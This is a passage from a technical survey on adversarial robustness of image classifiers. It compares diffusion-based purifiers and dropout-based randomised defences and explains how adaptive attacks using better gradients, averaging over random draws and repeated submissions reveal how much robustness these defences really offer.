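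E[ ‖z − N(xₜ, t)‖² ],

where z is the noise, xₜ is the noisy image at noise level t, and N(xₜ, t) is the network's prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps, usually adding a small amount of fresh noise after each one. Training requires no adversarial examples. The model learns what natural images look like, so a defender can hope that it will remove any unnatural change.

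### DiffPure step by step

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the method on which most later purifiers build. It works in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the model's denoising from t* back to zero.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step takes a single calculation:

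x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z,

where x′ is the incoming image, z is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On a common schedule of 1,000 steps, α is about 0.79 after 150 steps. The picture then keeps 89% of its contrast and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. These models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so relative to the picture this is noise of about 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale.

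The choice of t* is a trade-off, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content that identifies the object. Nie and colleagues proved that as t* grows, the distribution of noisy adversarial images never moves further from the distribution of noisy clean ones. This result applies to whole collections of images. As Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*, it does not guarantee that any one image returns to its own class.

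The second result limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability, and provided the network's output stays bounded,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + C₁ · √(1/α − 1) + C₂ · ln(1/α),

where δ is the perturbation and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The last two terms grow with the noise. The bound is smallest when t* is zero, where it equals the size of the perturbation, so it describes the damage that noise can do but doesn't show that purification removes anything.

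### Why a small push survives large noise

At a budget of 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a norm of about 13.9 (0.25 · √3072), roughly eight times that maximum, so it seems the noise should mask the perturbation.

The noise, however, spreads at random over all 3,072 directions, while the perturbation points in only one. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the perturbation is seven times as large. In the linear example with weights of size 0.01, the attack lowers the score by 0.96, while the noise typically changes it by about 0.25 · √3072 · 0.01 ≈ 0.14.

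Suppose someone knows both the clean image and the attacked one, receives a noisy copy of one of them, and has to say which it is. The best possible guess is wrong with probability Φ(−1.74 / (2 · 0.25)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about once in 4,000 tries. To raise the error rate to one in four, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than the whole brightness range. (Defences with a mathematical proof rely on the overlap between such noisy copies, and some of them use diffusion models as denoisers.)

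Whether the perturbation survives therefore depends on the denoising step. The model will probably remove a perturbation that looks like speckle, but it may keep one that looks like a faint version of something found in natural images and rebuild the picture around it. An attacker with a good gradient through the model can search for perturbations that resemble natural content in this way.

### The early estimates and their gradients

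Computing that gradient with ordinary backpropagation requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Earlier work on purification avoided this problem by using BPDA or attacks that need no gradient.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that runs the denoising in reverse and recovers the intermediate images and the gradient along the way. Because the method stores no intermediate results, memory use stays constant however many steps the defence takes. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves such equations in finite steps, and the errors can add up until the gradient no longer matches the path the image actually took.

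When AutoAttack used this gradient with perturbations of up to 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which removes the same amount of noise as the defence but in fewer, longer steps. If the defence takes 100 steps, the attacker might take five over the same range, which cuts the memory to a twentieth and makes ordinary backpropagation possible. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier, but the attacker still tests each image on the real defence.

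All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | BPDA with EOT | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Surrogate process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Surrogate process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient, with the same attack, removed 27.5 percentage points of apparent robustness. With the poor gradient from the adjoint method, AutoAttack looked stronger than PGD, perhaps because one of its four attacks needs no gradient, but PGD with EOT was far stronger once the gradient improved. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the two attacks differed much less, leaving accuracies of 81.70% and 79.45%.

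Lee and Kim also evaluated SODEF, a defence based on differential equations. Without it, the underlying classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, accuracy was 57.76% when the attacker computed gradients with the adjoint method, but 49.28% with direct backpropagation. SODEF therefore made the classifier easier to attack, although the adjoint method had made it look useful.

BPDA was also a weak attack on other purifiers. The accuracy of GDMP, which steers denoising to keep the result close to the input image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Because BPDA treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, it ignores how the purifier responds to changes in its input, which is what an attacker most needs to exploit.

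Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using direct backpropagation where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise. Their detailed experiments used 200 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 512 test images. Later work has largely adopted this protocol. For instance, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments.

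### DiffHammer and repeated tries

A figure such as 46.84% applies to an attacker who submits each image once. But DiffPure draws new noise every time, and an attacker may be able to try again. DiffHammer, an attack built for diffusion purifiers, searches for and targets the random cleaning paths on which the purifier is vulnerable. Its evaluation framework also covers repeated submissions of each image.

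In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran DiffHammer with surrogate gradients against several purifiers, submitting each of 512 CIFAR-10 images ten times. With DiffPure, the classifier was correct on 40.64% of submissions on average, but it was correct on all ten for only 17.70% of the images.

Roughly a sixth of the images survived all ten tries. If every image had the same 40.64% chance of surviving each try, almost none would have survived all ten, so the vulnerability is uneven. For the remaining images, the purifier was right on about 28% of tries, and an attacker who can resubmit defeats nearly all of them.

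Because DiffPure is random, it can classify the same image correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, even without an attack. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.99%, but it classified only 73.69% of them correctly in all ten attempts. The undefended classifier, which has no randomness, scored 95.81% on both measures.

### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that denoising brings them closer. For PGD images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average L2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The purified images were also less similar to the originals on a measure designed to match human perception.

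Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own random noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly with fresh noise, the results spread over a radius of 3.28, but when they fixed the noise and varied the input image within a radius of 1.00, the results stayed within a radius of 0.24. With the same noise, the purifier therefore moves a clean image and its attacked versions to nearly the same place, which can protect the classifier even though that place is some way from the original image.

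To separate the two effects, Liu and Wei let the attacker use the same random draws that the defence would later use. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They note that another group that fixed the randomness in the same way measured 16.8% for DiffPure.

They regard the accuracy under fixed randomness as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. That attribution is open to dispute, because fixing the random draws gives the attacker information that even a white-box attacker normally lacks. The test measures how much the denoising contributes by itself, which is different from robust accuracy.

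Some of the gap also comes from a weak attack in the comparison. The 71.9% accuracy was measured against PGD without averaging over draws. Adding that averaging (EOT) lowered it to 59.3%, and Lee and Kim's version of the same attack had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%.

Liu and Wei predict that EOT would lower the accuracy further if it averaged over many more draws. They compared the perturbations that PGD finds for two different fixed draws and measured a correlation of only 0.08, so each draw behaves almost like a separate model with its own weak direction. The EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular draw, and they expect more averaging to raise this figure. There is probably a limit, because if the best perturbations for different draws have a pairwise correlation of 0.08 and no other shared structure, the average of infinitely many has a correlation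 of √0.08, or about 0.29, with each. By this rough calculation, more computation would help an attacker who gets one try, but not enough to match one who knows the draw. An attacker who gets many tries can wait for a favourable draw.

The accuracy that remains with the randomness fixed depends closely on how much the purifier shrinks differences between images. Liu and Wei measured the shrinkage with random perturbations of the same size as the attack:

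| Noising steps | Size of a random perturbation after purification | Accuracy with fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Purification with 100 noising steps shrinks a random change of 8/255 to about 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier. That is small enough for many images to still be classified correctly, even though the classifier has had no adversarial training. But purification mainly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural. It leaves changes that lead from one natural image to another largely intact, a limit it shares with PCA.

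### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that cleans the image several times in a row, raising the noise level from one run to the next. With eight runs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82% under PGD with EOT at 8/255, nine percentage points higher than DiffPure's.

FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a flow, a network that learns a velocity for every point between two collections of images. For a pair consisting of an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁, training minimises

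E[ ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² ], with xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁.

The network v thus learns to point from attacked images straight towards clean ones, and purification follows the directions it predicts from t = 0 to t = 1. This version adds no noise. Another version, closer to DiffPure, learns to turn noise into images. It mixes the input image with 15% noise, then adds more noise between denoising steps.

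Collaert and colleagues compared both versions with earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10. One of these purifiers, ADBM, is DiffPure with a diffusion model further trained on adversarial noise.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD, unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, average try | DiffHammer, right on all ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| GDMP | 92.41% | 91.48% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
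| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 32.35% | 13.15% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD images | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, with noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |

The version of FlowPure trained on PGD images has the best clean accuracy and the best result against the unaware attacker, but it fails almost completely once the attacker takes the purifier into account. GDMP and ADBM also beat DiffPure on clean images but do worse under DiffHammer. The noisy version of FlowPure has a small lead under the strongest attack, though this nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy averaged over tries is 16.06%, against 15.87% for DiffPure.

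Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested offers practical protection against an attacker with full gradient access. They argue for more attention to attackers who know the classifier but not the purifier, since many deployed systems use public classifiers. That is a legitimate setting to study, but even a very simple defence can stop many attacks in it. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, report that converting AutoAttack's ImageNet images back to whole-number pixel values stopped about 38% of them from fooling the classifier, though an attacker who expects the conversion can allow for it.

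Unlike purifiers that keep the noise low, NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure and then prevents the picture from drifting into another class. At each denoising step it pulls the picture towards a target, which is the incoming image plus a random offset. The offset has a minimum and a maximum length, so the result ends up near the input without matching it. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on throughout, the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture, and accuracy under attack dropped to nearly zero.

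NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could backpropagate through the whole process instead of using a surrogate. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, it kept 59.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is the best single-try result for a purifier at that budget, and the full gradient makes it more credible than the early DiffPure figures. However, Nguyen and colleagues tested only general attacks and left attacks designed around NADD's extra noise and correction step to future work. Repeated submissions would probably also lower the figure, as they did for every other random purifier in the comparison above.

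### Changes that are not added noise

DiffPure treats an attack as something added to the image, but real attackers can also blur, partly cover or distort it. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers against adversarial versions of all three. The distortion attack shifts each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to three positions, smoothing the shifts so that the result still looks natural.

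| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | NAPPure, told the type of attack | NAPPure, not told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added perturbation, 8/255 | 79.10% | 82.81% | 76.56% |
| Blur | 59.38% | 66.40% | 60.54% |
| Patch covering 7 by 7 pixels | 69.73% | 76.75% | 76.37% |
| Distortion | 23.06% | 48.24% | 25.39% |

Any spatial distortion of an image can be written as an added perturbation, which is the difference between the distorted image and the original. But shifting an edge by a pixel or two greatly changes the pixel values along it, so this perturbation is far larger than the ones DiffPure was designed for. Noise strong enough to cover it would also erase the differences between classes. A slightly distorted image may also look perfectly natural, in which case the denoiser has nothing to correct.

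NAPPure instead searches for a clean image x and a set of distortion settings a that together explain the incoming picture x′. It minimises

‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(a) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − f(x, a)‖²,

where f applies the distortion and D is the diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small when x looks like a natural image, the second penalises extreme settings, and the third requires that distorting x reproduces the picture received. The defender has to know the form of f. When the defence had to cover all four types at once, its accuracy against distortion was barely better than DiffPure's.

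The absolute figures are probably too high. DiffPure's 79.10% against added perturbations is well above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured at the same budget, although Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model. NAPPure runs 500 optimisation steps per image, and such a long computation makes an attack's gradients unreliable, so its lead should be confirmed with a stronger attack. DiffPure's failure against distortion doesn't need this confirmation, because a weak attack can only make a defence look better than it is.

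Some attackers use a diffusion model to create from scratch a picture that people recognise as one thing and the classifier labels as another. Dai and colleagues argue that existing defences offer only limited protection against these images, which have no original to restore and no perturbation to remove.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Nguyen and colleagues compare purifiers with adversarially trained networks that use the same classifier design, a WideResNet-28-10. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD attacks on the purifiers include EOT. The first row shows the strongest of the three adversarially trained networks they list.

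| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |

Purifiers lead under AutoAttack, but the lower of the two figures in each row is the tighter bound on robust accuracy. By that measure, adversarial training reaches 63.38% and NADD 59.52%. Adversarially trained networks are also deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image ten times. Amini and colleagues adversarially trained a network of a different design, which reached 75.28% under AutoAttack at this budget and had better clean accuracy than any purifier in the table.

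Purifiers compare better with adversarially trained networks under the L2 norm. At a budget of 0.5, NADD's lower figure was 81.03% and Lee and Kim's purifier reached 83.59%, against 78.80% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. Those networks were trained specifically for L2 attacks, whereas a purifier needs no training for a particular norm. This helps a defender who can't predict the form of the attack, provided the attack consists of small added changes.

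On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, RobustBench's standard budget. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but Amini and colleagues had already reported 62.12% under the same attack and budget in 2024. The adversarially trained models that Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison were older and reached at most 39.11%. NADD's figure also comes from AutoAttack alone, which had proved much weaker than the other attack against random purifiers on CIFAR-10.

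Adversarial training takes a lot of computation while the model is learning but adds none when it makes a prediction, whereas purification adds computation for every image. On an H100, a high-end graphics processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure, 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight runs and 1.08 seconds for NADD. At those speeds, the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would take about 57 hours, 27 days and 15 hours respectively. Dai and colleagues claim an average 44-fold speed-up over earlier diffusion defences with a method that blurs the image and then restores its detail with a diffusion model for enlarging pictures.

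Testing a purifier against attacks takes even more computation than using it. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times for each image. At DiffPure's ImageNet speed, that would take more than four and a half hours per image, not counting gradient computation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cut PGD from 200 steps to 20 on ImageNet, and most of these studies test on only 512 images. With 512 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points. NADD's lead over the previous best purifier on ImageNet (2.1 points) and FlowPure's average lead over DiffPure under DiffHammer (2.5 points) are both close to that standard error.

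## Dropout and other randomness inside the network

Much of diffusion purifiers' resistance to a single attack comes from randomness, but cleaning one image can take seconds. Dropout adds randomness with far less computation, because it only switches off some of the classifier's own units.

Take a layer whose units produce the outputs h. Dropout multiplies them by a random mask m and rescales the survivors:

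ĥ = (m ⊙ h) / (1 − ρ).

Each entry of m is 0 with probability ρ, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. At a rate of 0.5, rescaling doubles the outputs that are kept, so a unit with an output of 3 passes on either 0 or 6. The average stays at 3, so later layers receive signals of the usual size. A layer of 200 units has 2²⁰⁰ possible masks, each giving a different thinned network.

Dropout normally runs only during training, with a new mask for each training image. A defender can keep it on during prediction, or run the same image through the network with many masks and treat disagreement among the predictions as a sign of an attack.

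### Dropout in training alone

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training with dropout does little to make a network harder to fool. They trained several small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The networks were about as vulnerable as one trained without dropout, whether or not dropout stayed on during prediction. The network trained without dropout had 89.8% accuracy on clean images, which fell to 66.3% when the attacker changed each pixel by one brightness step and to 56.4% with two.

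Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, ran stronger attacks on MNIST networks. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded. The saliency map attack changes the most influential pixels, a few at a time. The dropout rate during training was 0.7 in the first two rows and 0.3 in the last.

| Attack | No defence | Dropout in training only | Dropout in training and prediction |
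|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 40.67% | 22.74% | 16.44% |
| Saliency map | 91.89% | 90.67% | 26.78% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 13.89% |

Dropout during training nearly halved the success of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, but had almost no effect on the other two attacks. A defender who tested only with the one-step method would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust, when the attack was just weak.

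There is less evidence on dropout combined with adversarial training. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) measured the average L2 change that a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed on three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
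|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Dropout and adversarial training | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Random spiking | 2.06 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Random spiking and adversarial training | 2.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Dropout alone made no difference on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network somewhat easier to fool. Adding adversarial training helped on the two simpler datasets and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Ge and colleagues did not test adversarial training without dropout, so the comparison doesn't show how much dropout contributed. They also made their training examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for small changes. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence of how dropout would combine with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

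Ge and colleagues introduced random spiking, a variant of dropout. During training, it replaces the outputs of some units after the first convolutional layer with random values from the layer's current range, instead of with zeros. It roughly doubled the change an attack needed on CIFAR-10, but raised the error rate on clean images from 4.38% to 5.59%. Even when random spiking was combined with adversarial training, the change needed was 0.39, well below the limit of 1.0 that Ge and colleagues set because larger changes could make the attack visible.

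They also built images to fool eight separately trained CIFAR-10 networks at once. This took an average change of 0.25 with standard training and 0.26 with dropout. Dropout therefore had a negligible effect in this test, though it might be expected to make separately trained networks differ more and so share fewer weaknesses.

### Defensive Dropout

Wang and colleagues' main proposal, Defensive Dropout, keeps the dropout masks on during prediction. The defender trains the network at whatever dropout rate gives the best clean accuracy, then fixes the weights and raises the dropout rate used for prediction step by step until clean accuracy has fallen as far as the defender will accept. The networks had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, with masks only on the first fully connected layer (200 units for MNIST, 256 for CIFAR-10).

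On MNIST, a dropout rate of 0.5 at prediction time cut the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.7 cut the attack's success rate to 43.33%, with clean accuracy of 77%. The attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 needed an average L2 change of about 1.1.

The attacker in these tests knew the weights, the layer with the masks and both dropout rates. The attack searched for the constant c in ten rounds of 100 gradient steps each. At every step it computed the gradient through a randomly thinned network, as in training with dropout. Wang and colleagues found that these gradients varied more from one random network to the next as the dropout rate increased, and they identify this variance as the key to the defence.

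If so, the defence relies on stochastic gradients, which an attacker can counter by averaging gradients over random draws (EOT). Wang and colleagues do not describe averaging over masks within a step. Their optimiser, Adam, combines gradients from successive steps, which smooths out some of the noise, but each of those gradients is computed on a different version of the image.

### How quickly averaging removes the noise

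The effect of averaging is easy to calculate for a linear layer with the score Σ wᵢhᵢ. Without dropout, the gradient with respect to hᵢ is wᵢ. At a rate of 0.5, it is 2wᵢ if the mask keeps the unit and 0 if the mask drops it. The mean is

½ · 2wᵢ + ½ · 0 = wᵢ,

which is the correct value. Both possible values lie exactly |wᵢ| away from the mean, so the standard deviation is |wᵢ|, as large as the entry itself. Averaging over 20 independent masks reduces it to |wᵢ|/√20, or about 22% of the entry's size.

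A pixel usually affects the score through many units, and their effects partly cancel. Suppose 256 units contribute to the gradient for one pixel, 136 of them +1 and 120 of them −1, so the true gradient is 16. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives each contribution a variance of 1, so the sum has a standard deviation of √256, or 16. With a single mask, the computed gradient has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and PGD then moves the pixel the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over 20 masks reduces the standard deviation to 3.6, and the sign is then wrong about four times in a million.

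At higher dropout rates, the attacker has to average over more masks. For a rate ρ, the standard deviation of a single entry is |wᵢ|·√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so at 0.7 the attacker needs 47 masks to reduce it to 22% of |wᵢ|. Even this adds little computation against Defensive Dropout, because the masks affect only one layer near the output. The attacker can run the convolutional layers once per step and repeat only the last few layers for each mask.

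Gradient noise may not fully explain the low success rates. On MNIST, a dropout rate of 0.1 at prediction time cut the attack's success from 100% to 24.66%, and raising the rate to 0.3 made almost no further difference. At 0.1, the standard deviation of a gradient entry is only a third of the entry's size. Dropping a tenth of the units in one layer is also unlikely to remove three quarters of a network's adversarial examples. More likely, the Carlini-Wagner attack's images tend to lie just past the boundary between two labels, where a slightly different mask can restore the correct label. An attacker can overcome this by setting a wider margin, which requires a somewhat larger change to the image.

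The attacks were also targeted, and untargeted ones would probably have succeeded more often.

### Goel's test

In *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, Goel (2020) reported similar gains from dropout at prediction time on MNIST and recommended it as the main defence for phones and other small devices. Goel applied dropout to three layers at rates of 45%, 3% and 7.5%, chosen by a search that scored each possible rate on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

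| Images | No defence | Dropout during prediction | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 0.1 | 23% | 79% | 84% |
| PGD, budgets 0.1 and 0.3 | 20% | 62.5% | 65% |

The autoencoder was slightly more accurate under attack but took eight times as long per prediction.

Goel doesn't say which network the adversarial images came from. If they were made on the undefended network, the test used a transfer attack by someone unaware of the defence. If they were made on the network with dropout, the attack would still have needed to average over masks, which Goel doesn't mention. In either case, the increase from 23% to 79% doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do.

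The PGD attack also looks weak. It left the undefended network with 20% accuracy, even with budgets of up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had reduced an undefended MNIST network to 6.4% at that budget with just the one-step method. Goel's explanation of the defence is also doubtful, because Goel assumes that adversarial examples alter a few pixels on which a few units depend, whereas the fast gradient sign method alters every pixel.

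Goel acknowledges that the tests covered only two untargeted attacks and one dataset of greyscale images. He also calls for tests with attacks that don't use gradients. An adaptive test would also need to average the loss over masks and count how often the network fails when the attacker resubmits an image.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Ordinary dropout is equally likely to drop any unit, so using it at test time can damage a network trained without it. Dhillon and colleagues designed stochastic activation pruning (SAP) to avoid this by mostly dropping units with small outputs. A defender can therefore add SAP to a trained network without retraining it.

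For a layer with outputs h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP draws units at random, with replacement, and gives unit j the probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

on each draw. After r draws, the chance that the unit has come up at least once is

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

SAP sets every unit that was never drawn to zero and divides the others by qⱼ, which keeps their average output unchanged. Suppose four units have outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP makes four draws. It keeps the largest unit 87% of the time and the smallest 34% of the time. When it keeps the smallest, it multiplies that unit's output by about 2.9. Few draws add a lot of randomness and lower clean accuracy, while many draws leave the network nearly unchanged. Dhillon and colleagues suggest as many draws as the layer has units, which keeps about 63% of them if their outputs are equal.

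They evaluated SAP mainly with the fast gradient sign method, using gradients averaged over several draws. They also added SAP to an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%, and accuracy under attack rose by 7.8 percentage points when the attacker could change each pixel by 16 brightness steps. SAP made little difference when the attacker was limited to small changes.

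In their 2018 audit, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked SAP over many steps, averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step, and concluded that SAP made the network no more robust. Their conclusion was right, but they had tested a faulty implementation. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that SAP averages the network's output over many random passes before choosing a label, a step Carlini had left out. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without it, he had doubled the number of draws per layer, which made the network much less random.

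Dhillon and Carlini restored the recommended number of draws and averaged each prediction over 100 passes. The 2018 attack then produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial examples made on the network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time when transferred to the network with SAP, which suggested gradient masking.

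They therefore used BPDA, with the original network (no units dropped) as the stand-in. Accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The calculation for the linear layer helps explain why this worked. There, the gradient of the full network equals the average over infinitely many masks, so the attacker gets that average without sampling. SAP also applies masks at every layer, and the noise builds up from one layer to the next. Along a single path through ten layers, each with dropout at a rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gradient is √(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 32 times its mean. Averaging ten draws reduces this only to about ten times the mean. This overstates the noise in a real network, which adds up many paths and so cancels some of it, but it suggests how an attack that averages a few draws could fail even though the underlying network had almost no robustness.

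Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA's incorrect gradients often weaken an attack. They found the error in the copy only because both papers had published their code. They add that the need for a different number of draws should have raised suspicion at the time.

Other defences use noise instead of masks. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes one that adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer, during both training and prediction. The defender can set one noise level for the first layer and another for the rest.

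### Disagreement between masks as an alarm

An adversarial image that fools one thinned network may not fool the next, and a defender can use that disagreement to detect it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed running each image through the network L times with dropout on and computing

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖².

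Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities under one random mask, and both sums run over the L masks. U is the total variance of the probabilities. If every mask gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the masks give (0.9, 0.1) for two classes and the other half give (0.1, 0.9), the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.50, and U is 0.32. The system rejects any image whose U exceeds a threshold τ.

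Feinman and colleagues combined this measure with a second one, which measures how closely the values in the network's last hidden layer resemble those of training images with the same label. They expected the two to catch different kinds of adversarial image. In some cases, the combined detector gave a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary or noisy one at least 90% of the time.

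Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout measure separately, with 30 masks and a threshold of 0.02. In the two-class example, an image reaches that threshold if its probabilities typically vary by ten percentage points. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency map attacks and rejected less than 1% of clean ones. When they used their own stronger attack without adapting it to the detector, the detector still caught 75% of the attack images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

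Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class. They gave this class the score

(1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z(x)ᵢ,

where Z(x)ᵢ are the network's raw scores. The extra class wins whenever U exceeds the threshold, so an image that gets its target label from the combined function has also evaded the detector. The same approach had defeated other detectors, but here the defence still caught 60% of the images.

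The reason was a poor loss function. U is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, whereas raw scores usually vary by only one, so no single value of the attack's constant c worked well throughout the search.

For the second attack, Carlini and Wagner left U out altogether. They sampled K masks, which gave them K fixed networks with raw scores Z₁ to Z_K, and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses:

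ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓ(Zⱼ, x′), for j = 1 to K.

If enough sampled networks confidently give the target label, a network with a new mask will probably give it too. The predictions then agree, so U is small even though the attack never computes it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Averaging the loss over sampled masks is the same idea as EOT. It was available a year before Defensive Dropout and would be a natural test of that defence too.

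With dropout, the attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to where people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible.

Carlini and Wagner trained a second MNIST network on different data, and 90% of the images fooled it too, although the attack had not used that network. Raising the average change to 4.23 increased this to 98%. They concluded that dropout made a white-box attack nearly as hard as a transfer attack, since in both cases the attacker needs an image that works on networks whose exact form is unknown. On CIFAR-10, an image had to be changed about four times as much to transfer to another network, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase.

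For this reason, they judged dropout the only one of the ten detection methods they studied that was "not completely broken", and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. That judgement is relative to the other nine methods. An average change of 1.1 is more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5 that later became standard on CIFAR-10, so many of these attacks would exceed that limit. But the attacks were targeted, and an untargeted attack or a more thorough search would probably find smaller changes. The result therefore shows that dropout made this particular attack need larger changes, but not how much robustness remains at a fixed budget.

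### The trade-off between randomness and tolerance

To protect a network, random masks must change its response to adversarial images while leaving its response to ordinary images largely unchanged, so that clean accuracy stays high. Training with dropout teaches the network to tolerate the masks, which can make them less useful as a defence. Dropout gave no extra robustness in tests by Dhillon and colleagues, who suspected this was because training had encouraged every mask to produce a similar function.

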